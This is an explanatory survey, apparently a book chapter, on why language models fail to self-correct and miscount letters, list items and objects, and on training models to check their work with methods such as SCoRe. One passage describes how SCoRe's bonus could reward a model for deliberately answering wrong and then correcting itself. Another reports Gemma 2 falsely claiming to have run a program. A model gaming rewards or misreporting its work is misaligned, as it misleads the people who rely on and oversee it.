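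In the unaided version, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. In one problem, Christina is buying $2 gift bags for a party. She has invited 16 people and expects a quarter of them not to come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days, but on review it reported a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer.

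In both cases the instruction was to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried other wordings. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its score after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a drop of one question in 200 each time. With the same neutral wording, the score of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K. Unaided review did not improve any model's score, and how far the score fell depended on the model and the wording of the request.

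Some of Self-Refine's gains came from making up for an unclear first prompt. In the task with many concepts, the original prompt did not make clear that the sentence had to include all of them, but the feedback stage had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, compared with 67.0% after self-correction in the original study. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

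"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023) tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Having a model review answers takes extra computation, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same amount.

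### How a review can lower accuracy

A model can be fairly good at spotting its mistakes and still do worse after reviewing its answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. On review, it flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. It then revises every flagged answer, correcting 6 of the 12 wrong ones and spoiling 8 of the 16 right ones. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

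This reviewer judged 76 of the 100 answers correctly, and wrong answers were three times as likely to be flagged as right ones. The trouble is that there were four times as many right answers to spoil. In general:

new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × d × r − a × f × s

Here a is the original accuracy, d is the share of wrong answers that the review flags, and r is the share of those flagged answers that the revision corrects. Similarly, f is the share of right answers that the review flags, and s is the share of those that the revision makes wrong. In the example, d is 0.6, f is 0.2, and r and s are both 0.5. A review with these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, leave it unchanged at 75% and lower it from 95% to 87%. As models get better at a task, a review has to flag a smaller share of right answers to improve accuracy. If a program stops the review whenever the answer is right,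 f is zero and accuracy can't fall.

The arithmetic also explains how Kadavath and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could both be right. If the model in the example withholds the 28 answers it flagged instead of revising them, 64 of the remaining 72 are right, so accuracy among the answers it gives rises from 80% to 89%. Kadavath and colleagues measured this kind of improvement when they looked only at answers with a P(True) above 50%. An imperfect check can therefore help decide which answers to trust, or which to pass to a person, even when automatically revising the flagged answers would do harm.

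### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed review might mean that the model did not find the error or that it could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words, closing brackets and keeping track of shuffled objects. In one chain, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left "hypochlorite" out of its list in the fourth step. It put the word back in the next step, so the final answer was still correct.

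People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Asking about each step separately often helped models locate mistakes, but it also made them more likely to find fault with a correct chain, perhaps because each extra question is another chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 40% of correct ten-step chains.

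To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave a program the location of the first mistake, and it deleted everything from that step on. PaLM 2 then rewrote the step, with up to eight attempts to produce something different from the original, and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers. Starting again from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped. But the title somewhat overstates the result by claiming that models can correct errors. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and PaLM 2 only had to replace the faulty step, not explain what was wrong with it.

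Even with the true location of the faulty step, the procedure made some right answers wrong, because a chain with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. On the shuffled objects task, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. These figures are uncertain because the 6.7% represents only three of 45 chains.

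They also trained a smaller model to find mistakes. It did better than PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, even though its training had not included the puzzle it was tested on. But its best score was 38%, and in simulations the repairs generally did more good than harm only when the mistake was located correctly about 60% to 70% of the time.

Locating errors remained difficult after 2023. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the mistake in a student's solution even when they also had a correct solution to compare it with.

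### Defending an early mistake

Whether a model writes its answer or its reasons first also affects whether it detects a mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before explaining why.

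GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The models cannot reliably answer such questions in a single step, but they commit to an answer in their first word. Training favours text that fits what came before, so the explanation tends to support that answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Nearly all the remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims, because an early mistake in a chain of thought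 can have the same effect as a mistaken first word.

GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, but all the numbers were prime and the answer to every senator and flight question was "no", so a model that leaned toward the wrong answer on one kind of question would get nearly all of that kind wrong. The claims that the models checked were all false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the 87% doesn't show how many true claims GPT-4 would also have rejected. A general tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain the 87%, however, because GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" to more than half of the senator and flight questions.

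### GPT-4 as its own checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured both kinds of checking error, using puzzles whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for moving blocks into a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar names disguised.

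GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 or a program checked it. If the checker rejected the solution, GPT-4 tried again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, GPT-4 received only the original prompt each time, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved.

| Puzzle | One try | GPT-4 checks | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh tries, program checks |
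|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The failure was clearest in graph colouring. In a separate test with 500 colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Only five of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly overall, while a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. Its criticisms included connections that did not exist and often missed the real conflict. In the main experiment, it could therefore discard a correct colouring and end up with a worse one.

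Self-criticism did help in Blocksworld, raising the number of problems GPT-4 solved from 40 to 55. The model rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans and caught 281 of 345 faulty ones. The formula above predicts an improvement here because the starting score was low and there were few false alarms.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little and that most of the gain came from making many guesses and reliably picking the right one. A programmer with a good automatic test is in the same position, so pass@4 is the relevant measure there. The conclusion holds for three of the puzzles but not for Blocksworld, where feedback that named the first error led to 87 solved problems, compared with 68 for fresh tries.

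### When checking is easier than solving

Some problems in computer science have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Colouring a large network so that connected points have different colours can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a colouring only requires comparing the two colours at the ends of each connection. When GPT-4 checks a colouring, it generates text about the connections rather than running this procedure, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as when it chose the colours.

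Stechly and colleagues suspect that how hard a problem is in this formal sense matters little to a model that relies mostly on retrieving similar text. Their planning results support this. Checking a plan takes the same steps in Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. Familiar names evidently helped it a great deal, much as it decoded likely messages more easily in the cipher experiments.

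*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, found no convincing case in which a model improved its answers to general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the model itself. According to the survey, a test is fair only if the first answer is as good as the available information allows. If a model uses a search engine during the review, for example, it should also have one for its first attempt. Several studies that reported success did not meet this condition, including Self-Refine, which in some tasks gave the model misleading examples for the first draft and proper ones for the revision.

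Kamoi and colleagues did find some tasks for which self-correction works. One is listing several items, such as politicians born in New York. The model can check each name with a separate question, and recalling where one person was born is easier than thinking of many people born in the same place. Similarly, checking the claim that 13 divides 9,677 takes much less work than deciding whether 9,677 is prime.

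Answers are also easy to check when you can see directly whether they meet the requirements, for example when a sentence must contain five given words. Kamoi and colleagues put Game of 24 in this group because a person can easily work out whether an expression equals 24. But GPT-4 did this unreliably, rejecting 21% of the correct expressions that Stechly and colleagues showed it. When they asked it to calculate the value first, it got 24 for 81.6% of the correct expressions but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated the value correctly and still rejected the expression.

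The survey found much stronger evidence for self-correction with reliable outside feedback, such as error messages from running a program. Fine-tuning models to give feedback also worked, but often took more than 100,000 examples. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to check their own work.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked at the question again with 37 models, including some reasoning models, on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. For the 100 answers in the example above, the gain is 89% minus 80%, or about nine points. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, but mainly when a different model did it. Models gained little from checking their own answers on any kind of task, and the better a model was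 at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate review because they already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But a model can write "let me check" without checking properly, so these counts alone do not measure how many errors the newer models catch.

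## 2024 to 2025: why models miscount letters, list items and objects in pictures

### Three r's in "strawberry"

In August 2024, screenshots spread online of chatbots answering "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", which has three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) quotes a conversation in which a user spelled the word out and counted all three. The chatbot replied that this was a clever way of splitting the word, but that there were still only two. The novelist John Scalzi wrote that you could get a chatbot to give the right number, then repeat the question in the same conversation and get the wrong number again.

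The usual explanation is that the model receives tokens instead of letters. As *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains, a sequence of letters becomes a token if it is common enough, whether or not it is a meaningful part of a word. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, which saves computation. A typical split of "strawberry" is "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three code numbers. To count the r's, it must have learned that the first code stands for text with one r, the second for none and the third for two. The codes don't contain this information, so the model has to learn it from training text that happens to reveal how words are spelled.

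If this explanation is right, models should do better when each letter is a separate token. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right answer when the user first asked them to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, answered correctly without this help in about 22 seconds.

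But the chatbot in the quoted conversation had the word spelled out and still kept answering "two". *The First Impression Problem* (2025) prints a chain of thought in which a reasoning model correctly found an r in the third, eighth and ninth places. It then wrote that it must be wrong, because it remembered the word having two, and checked several more times before settling on three. So the model also had an expected answer that conflicted with its count. One Language Log reader suggested that this expectation might arise because people who ask about the r's in "strawberry" usually want to know whether to write "bery" or "berry", and "two" is the right answer to that question. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits the idea that a model's errors tend to resemble familiar text.

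*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested letter counting in small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Their accuracy was close to the 33% that random guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly every question, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

By November 2025, the leading models answered the original "strawberry" question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still making mistakes on variants, including made-up words and a "strawberry" with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. These mistakes appear in a few screenshots from someone trying to trip the models up, so they don't show how often such errors happened. Still, a correct answer about "strawberry" is no longer good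 evidence that a model can count letters.

### Moving the token boundaries

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested the token explanation by changing the tokens while keeping the letters the same. They generated strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini how many a's each contained. When the letters ran together, the tokenizer grouped two to four of them into each token. Adding spaces or commas between the letters put them in separate tokens, although a letter often shared its token with the space or comma next to it. Using both quotation marks and commas gave each letter its own token.

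The model either answered at once or counted aloud, writing down a running total after each letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 1,000 strings of each length.

| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, aloud | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
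| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Counting aloud greatly improved accuracy when each letter had its own token, but slightly reduced it on long strings whose tokens combined several letters. On those long strings, every wrong answer that GPT-4o mini gave after counting aloud was too low, as one would expect if the model doesn't detect that a token such as "abaa" contains three a's.

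The punctuation may also have helped by making it easier for the model to keep track of its position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which only counted aloud, got 50.6% of the long run-together strings right, 91.4% of those with commas and 87.3% of those with quotation marks and commas. Adding quotation marks separated the letters most cleanly, but Claude did worse with them, perhaps because they also made the text longer. Accuracy also depended on which letter was being counted. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's only 51.9%, even with a token for each letter. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that tokens for common letters carry other meanings that interfere with counting, as "a" does because it is also a word.

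Splitting text into tokens is a poor explanation for mistakes in counting whole items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), seven open models counted the items in lists of 3 to 15. Some lists contained common English words and others contained random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models did better on the random strings. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, was 92% accurate on them and 70% accurate on the words. If splitting items into tokens were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder to count. Models may have done better on them partly because random strings are easier to tell apart than ordinary words.

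The wrong answers also followed unusual patterns. In one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten items correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, because it tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. Llama usually undercounted. Ait Hou and colleagues could usually read the true count from the model's internal numbers even when its answer was wrong, so at least some of these errors arise after the model has processed the list.

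### Why an average is a poor counter

Attention has its own difficulty with counting, because it computes a weighted average, and an average does not record how many things went into it. Suppose a model has to count how often "cat" occurs in a text of 1,000 tokens. One way is to give every token the same weight, 1/1,000, and to use a value of 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else:

- 50 matches: 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.050
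- 51 matches: 51 × 1/1,000 = 0.051

One more match changes the share of matching tokens by 0.001 in a text of 1,000 tokens, by 0.01 in a text of 100, and by only 0.00001 in a text of 100,000. To recover the count, later layers have to multiply this share by the length of the text, which also multiplies any inaccuracy. If the share is 0.050, an error of 0.0006 in reading it shifts the count by 0.6 in the text of 1,000 tokens, enough to round to the wrong number, but by only 0.06 in the text of 100.

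To get a count from an average, the model also needs the length of the text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of the strings "10" and "1100". Half the digits in each string are 1s, so the average is the same, although the counts differ. A transformer with no information about the positions of its tokens cannot distinguish the two. Real models have this information, so they can count in principle, but the differences they rely on shrink as the text grows.

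Hahn (2019) had already proved a general version of this in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. He used the example of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a model has to take every digit into account. Hahn showed that swapping one symbol in an input of n symbols changes the numbers a transformer computes for its last token by at most a constant divided by n. As strings get longer, the numbers for an even string and an odd string that differ by one digit therefore become more similar, and the model's confidence in its answer falls towards 50%. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, avoids this problem because it can store "even" or "odd" and switch whenever it reads a 1, however long the string is.

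Hahn's proof concerns confidence rather than accuracy. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% is barely confident, but at temperature zero it would be right every time. Hahn explained that ruling out perfect accuracy for realistic transformers on similar problems would settle a long-open question in the theory of computation. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, to make it as confident as they liked. Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that transformers can express much more complicated facts about counts, such as whether one count is greater than the square of another. So transformers can count with suitable weights, but these results don't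 show that training will find those weights.

### More kinds of token than room to count them

A model may have to count any of the many kinds of token in a text, without being told in advance which one. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how much capacity this requires. They compared d, the length of the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token, with m, the number of different tokens in its vocabulary.

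If d is at least as large as m, one layer is enough. Each kind of token gets a list with a 1 in its own position and 0s everywhere else. Suppose the tokens are a, b and c, with the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the text "a a b c a", attention with equal weights averages the lists to get (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Multiplying by the length, 5, gives the count of each token, (3, 1, 1).

If d is smaller than m, the tokens have to share positions. With only two numbers per token, a could be (1, 0), b (0, 1) and c (0.6, 0.8). The text "a a c c c" then adds up to 3.8 in the first position, although it contains only two a's, because each c adds 0.6. Yehudai and colleagues proved that when m is at least twice d, the error in this kind of tally grows, for some texts, at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. Large language models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more and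 represent each token with several thousand numbers, so m is far more than twice d.

Another method works with much shorter lists. The model can give nearly all its attention to the tokens that match the one it is counting, so each of 50 matches gets a weight of 1/50, or 0.0200, and each of 51 gets 1/51, or about 0.0196. It must then convert this weight into a count. The gap between neighbouring counts is even smaller than in the first method, and Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part of the network that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the longest text it can handle.

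Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, with lists of 16 to 64 numbers and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Longer lists, more layers and more attention heads delayed this point but did not remove it. The paper's summary describes a sharp drop where m overtakes d, but the results section describes a steady decline, so the threshold is a rough guide to where problems start.

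Training also makes a big difference. In a later version of the paper, Yehudai and colleagues tested four language models that had to answer immediately. Each had 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got rapidly worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training had included much more code, mathematics or artificial logic exercises, did far better, though they also got worse with longer lists.

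The limits of attention matter for long texts and lists, but they don't explain why models miscount the r's in "strawberry". Even a crude average over its ten letters can distinguish two r's (0.2) from three (0.3). Tokens are the better explanation for miscounts in short words.

### Counting past fifty

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether transformers can count past the quantities they were trained on, as a child who knows that 21 follows 20 can count 21 apples without having practised on that many. They trained small models, with one to four layers, to write a running count for up to 50 identical items, and then gave them between 51 and 100. The models were perfect up to 50 with most ways of encoding position, and scored 0% beyond it. Teaching them to recite the numbers up to 100 as well made no difference, because they learned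 the order of the numbers but not how to use it to count more items.

Chang and Bisk then made the task easier by starting the count at different numbers. A sequence might begin at 45, making the first item number 46. The models were therefore trained on all the numbers up to 100, but never on more than 50 items at once. With four layers and rotary encoding, a way of representing position that many current models use, the best of five training runs was right 98.9% of the time on the longer sequences. The best runs with the other four encodings scored between 46% and 84%. Even the rotary model failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training. It also couldn't learn to count in repeating cycles of ten, which models with two of the other encodings did perfectly.

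Recurrent networks succeeded at this task with a single layer. They apply the same update after every item, so a network that learned to add one at the 30th item also adds one at the 80th. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, which developers simplified so they could train as quickly as transformers, did much worse.

When Chang and Bisk trained a model to count up to 100 of one item but only 50 of another, it could often count 100 of the second item too. This may explain why large language models count better than these small models. The large models' training data includes much of the internet and therefore many lists, so it covers most everyday counts but may not cover very long ones.

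### Counting aloud

A model can avoid part of the difficulty by writing out a running count. To count the r's in "strawberry", it could write each letter with the total so far: s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3. Each letter is now its own token, so the model no longer has to count letters inside a token such as "berry". At each step it needs only the next letter and the previous total. That total is in one place, so attention can put most of its weight there instead of averaging over the whole text.

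Writing down a running total also gives the model more steps. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that a model with N layers can carry out at most N operations one after another before it produces a token. If it counts item by item inside its layers, it runs out of layers on a long list. If it writes down each total, it goes through all its layers again for every item.

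Models still make mistakes on long counts. GPT-4o mini scored 96.8% on strings averaging 15 letters but only 56.1% on strings averaging 35. A constant error rate per letter would have given about 93% on the longer strings, so each step became less reliable as the text grew. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that kept a correct running count of r's but gave a final answer that drifted upwards as the working got longer. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step, it lost its place, added items that weren't in the list or falsely reported running a program.

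Losing one's place is worst when all the items look the same. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of one repeated symbol, such as the letter a separated by commas, to count without tools. They estimated the longest string each model could count exactly more than half the time. The median was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Models were nearly always right up to their limit and nearly always wrong soon after it. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100. The limit also depended on the punctuation. One leading model reached 89 items with commas between them but only 19 with section signs (§).

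Dai and Fan compared the same model with reasoning on and off in 77 cases. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero, though some models gained or lost a lot. Their explanation is that a written total is only useful if the model can tell which item it belongs to. For example, "w 1" marks a place in "strawberry" because the letters differ, but in a row of identical a's, "a 37" could refer to any of them.

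A second test supports this. The models had to keep track of four objects as they swapped places. The text described every swap, so the models could reread it and write down where each object was. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer histories than with it off, typically 4.6 times as long, while their counting limits rose by only 7%. A person can tick off identical items with a pencil, but a model that can run code can do even better by writing a one-line program that counts them exactly.

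### Circles, legs and stripes

Pictures pose a problem similar to the one tokens pose in text. A vision-language model typically cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the transformer handles much like a token. In *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI and eggs, Gao Huan, a cognition researcher at Chongqing Normal University, told Shangyou News that one egg can extend over several patches, and one patch can contain the edges of two eggs. The model has to put the pieces together and keep track of which eggs it has already counted.

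In an experiment Gao described, an open Qwen model was asked to count the objects in pictures containing 10 to 20 of them. It was right 10.0% of the time, barely better than guessing at random among the eleven possible totals. When the researchers drew lines dividing each picture into four areas, and still asked only for the total, accuracy rose to 50.4%. The lines didn't make the objects easier to recognise, so the model had probably been losing track of them rather than failing to recognise them.

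*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that models could count separate circles but had trouble with overlapping shapes, which young children learn to trace. The test showed the models five to nine interlocking circles arranged in two rows like the Olympic rings. It used 240 such pictures, with different sizes and line widths, and another 240 with pentagons. The researchers had suspected that the models' vision was in effect blurry, so that the models couldn't follow an outline where it crossed another. The paper's subtitle places the fault between vision and language, in "failing to translate detailed visual features into words".

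*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) suggests that models miscount objects in pictures mainly because they rely on what familiar things usually look like. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a bird three legs or a mammal five, and asked five models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, was right on none of the animals, 2% of the altered shoe and car logos, and 10% of the flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes.

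A model that couldn't see the legs and guessed between three, four and five would be right about a third of the time. A model that scores 2% must be choosing a wrong number systematically, most likely the usual number of legs, so poor vision alone can't explain the score. The researchers concluded that models answer mostly from memory instead of inspecting the picture.

Poor vision and strong expectations can work together, however. The formula for decoding ciphers applies here too:

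P(number given picture) ∝ P(number) × P(picture given number)

Suppose the details a model detects in a picture of a dog are 20 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. If four-legged dogs are 10,000 times more common than five-legged ones in its training data, four legs still comes out 500 times more likely. A person also expects four legs, but sees the fifth clearly enough to override that expectation. Models were slightly worse with birds than with mammals. Their accuracy was 1.01% for birds, compared with an average of 2.12% for all the animals, and the researchers suggest that thin legs are harder to detect. If so, detecting legs more reliably would help even if models stayed just as biased towards the usual number. Models still miscounted objects in pictures in late 2026, as the coffee mugs show.

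### Drawing thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a test of the opposite skill, drawing a given number of objects, spread on Chinese social media. Someone had asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a picture of 13 eggs, and complained that it kept drawing the wrong number even after admitting the mistake. A reporter from Shangyou News asked for 13 eggs on 19 November and got 12 in neat rows. When the reporter asked for 14, Doubao said it would add an egg to the previous picture, and drew 13. It also failed with 14 roses and 14 basketballs. Two other Chinese chatbots, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qianwen, made similar mistakes.

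These were only a few tries, but the problem is widespread. Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told China National Radio, in *AI画不对13个鸡蛋* (2026), that in public tests, image generators typically get the count right on the first try 30% to 50% of the time when asked to draw an exact number of similar objects above ten.

A model asked to count the eggs in a photograph can miss an egg, count one twice or give a typical number instead of the number shown. An image generator asked to draw a certain number of eggs can get the number wrong without miscounting, because it may not count them at all.

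Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, working on the whole picture at each step and using the user's request as a guide. Li Bohan of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics explained to the broadcaster that the network doesn't list 13 eggs, draw them one by one and check the total. The picture can therefore show the wrong number of eggs even when each egg looks perfect.

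The training pictures make 13 especially difficult. Eggs in China usually come in boxes of 12, 16 or 30, so there are few pictures of 13. Thirteen is also a prime number, so the eggs can't form a full rectangle except as a single line, and generators tend to produce tidy arrangements. Captions in the training data rarely say exactly where each object is, especially when one hides part of another. As with the five-legged dog, familiar examples pull the result towards the usual number, but here they affect how a model draws a picture rather than how it reads one.

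Wang suggested asking for eggs scattered on a table, which avoids the image of an egg box, or for rows of five, five and three. Another option is to generate 12 eggs and then add one. He warned that all three methods still depend on luck.

Drawing first and counting afterwards is more reliable. If a generator gets the number right 40% of the time and its tries are independent, at least one of four pictures will be right 87% of the time. A vision-language model that loses count above ten objects is a poor choice for picking out the right one. Li proposed having separate software detect and count the eggs so that the generator can correct a wrong number, with a person making the final check where necessary.

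## 2024 to 2026: training models to check their own work

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own reasoning, but those models had little training in doing so. From 2024, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in this skill. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

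### Why imitating corrections fails

A simpler approach is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune a model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model solved a competition mathematics problem, then was told to correct any error in its solution. The table gives percentages of 500 test problems. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

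| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
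| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which the original and revised answers were both right made it less likely to change answers, but it then corrected fewer mistakes. In the most extreme case, the review did not change whether any answer was right.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that a model's mistakes change as it trains, while the examples still contain the mistakes of the original model. In their tests, a model in training got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new answers. The other cause is that a model can do well on the training examples by learning to leave its answer almost unchanged.

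### SCoRe, step by step

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current mistakes, which removes the first cause but not the second. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In ordinary reinforcement learning runs, the model soon learned to repeat its first answer.

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, discourages this in two stages. During the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and the model pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It therefore has to earn its reward by revising. During the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

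bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 in total, two right answers score 2, two wrong ones score 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. A model could therefore score higher by getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

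In one test problem, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The trained model reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. When it reviewed its work, it replaced the 8 with 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. This reduced the product to 24, and the model then gave the correct answer, 3.

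When the trained model reviewed its answers to the 500 problems, it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right ones to wrong. Its accuracy rose by 4.4 points, whereas the original model's had fallen by 11.2. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Corrections played a larger part on programming tasks, where review raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with a gain of three points for the original model.

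Kumar and colleagues also trained a model only on getting its first answer right. Its first answers scored 61.8% on mathematics, slightly higher than SCoRe's, but its score fell to 59.4% after it reviewed them. So training the model to solve problems did not teach it to review its solutions.

### Rechecking that nobody asked for

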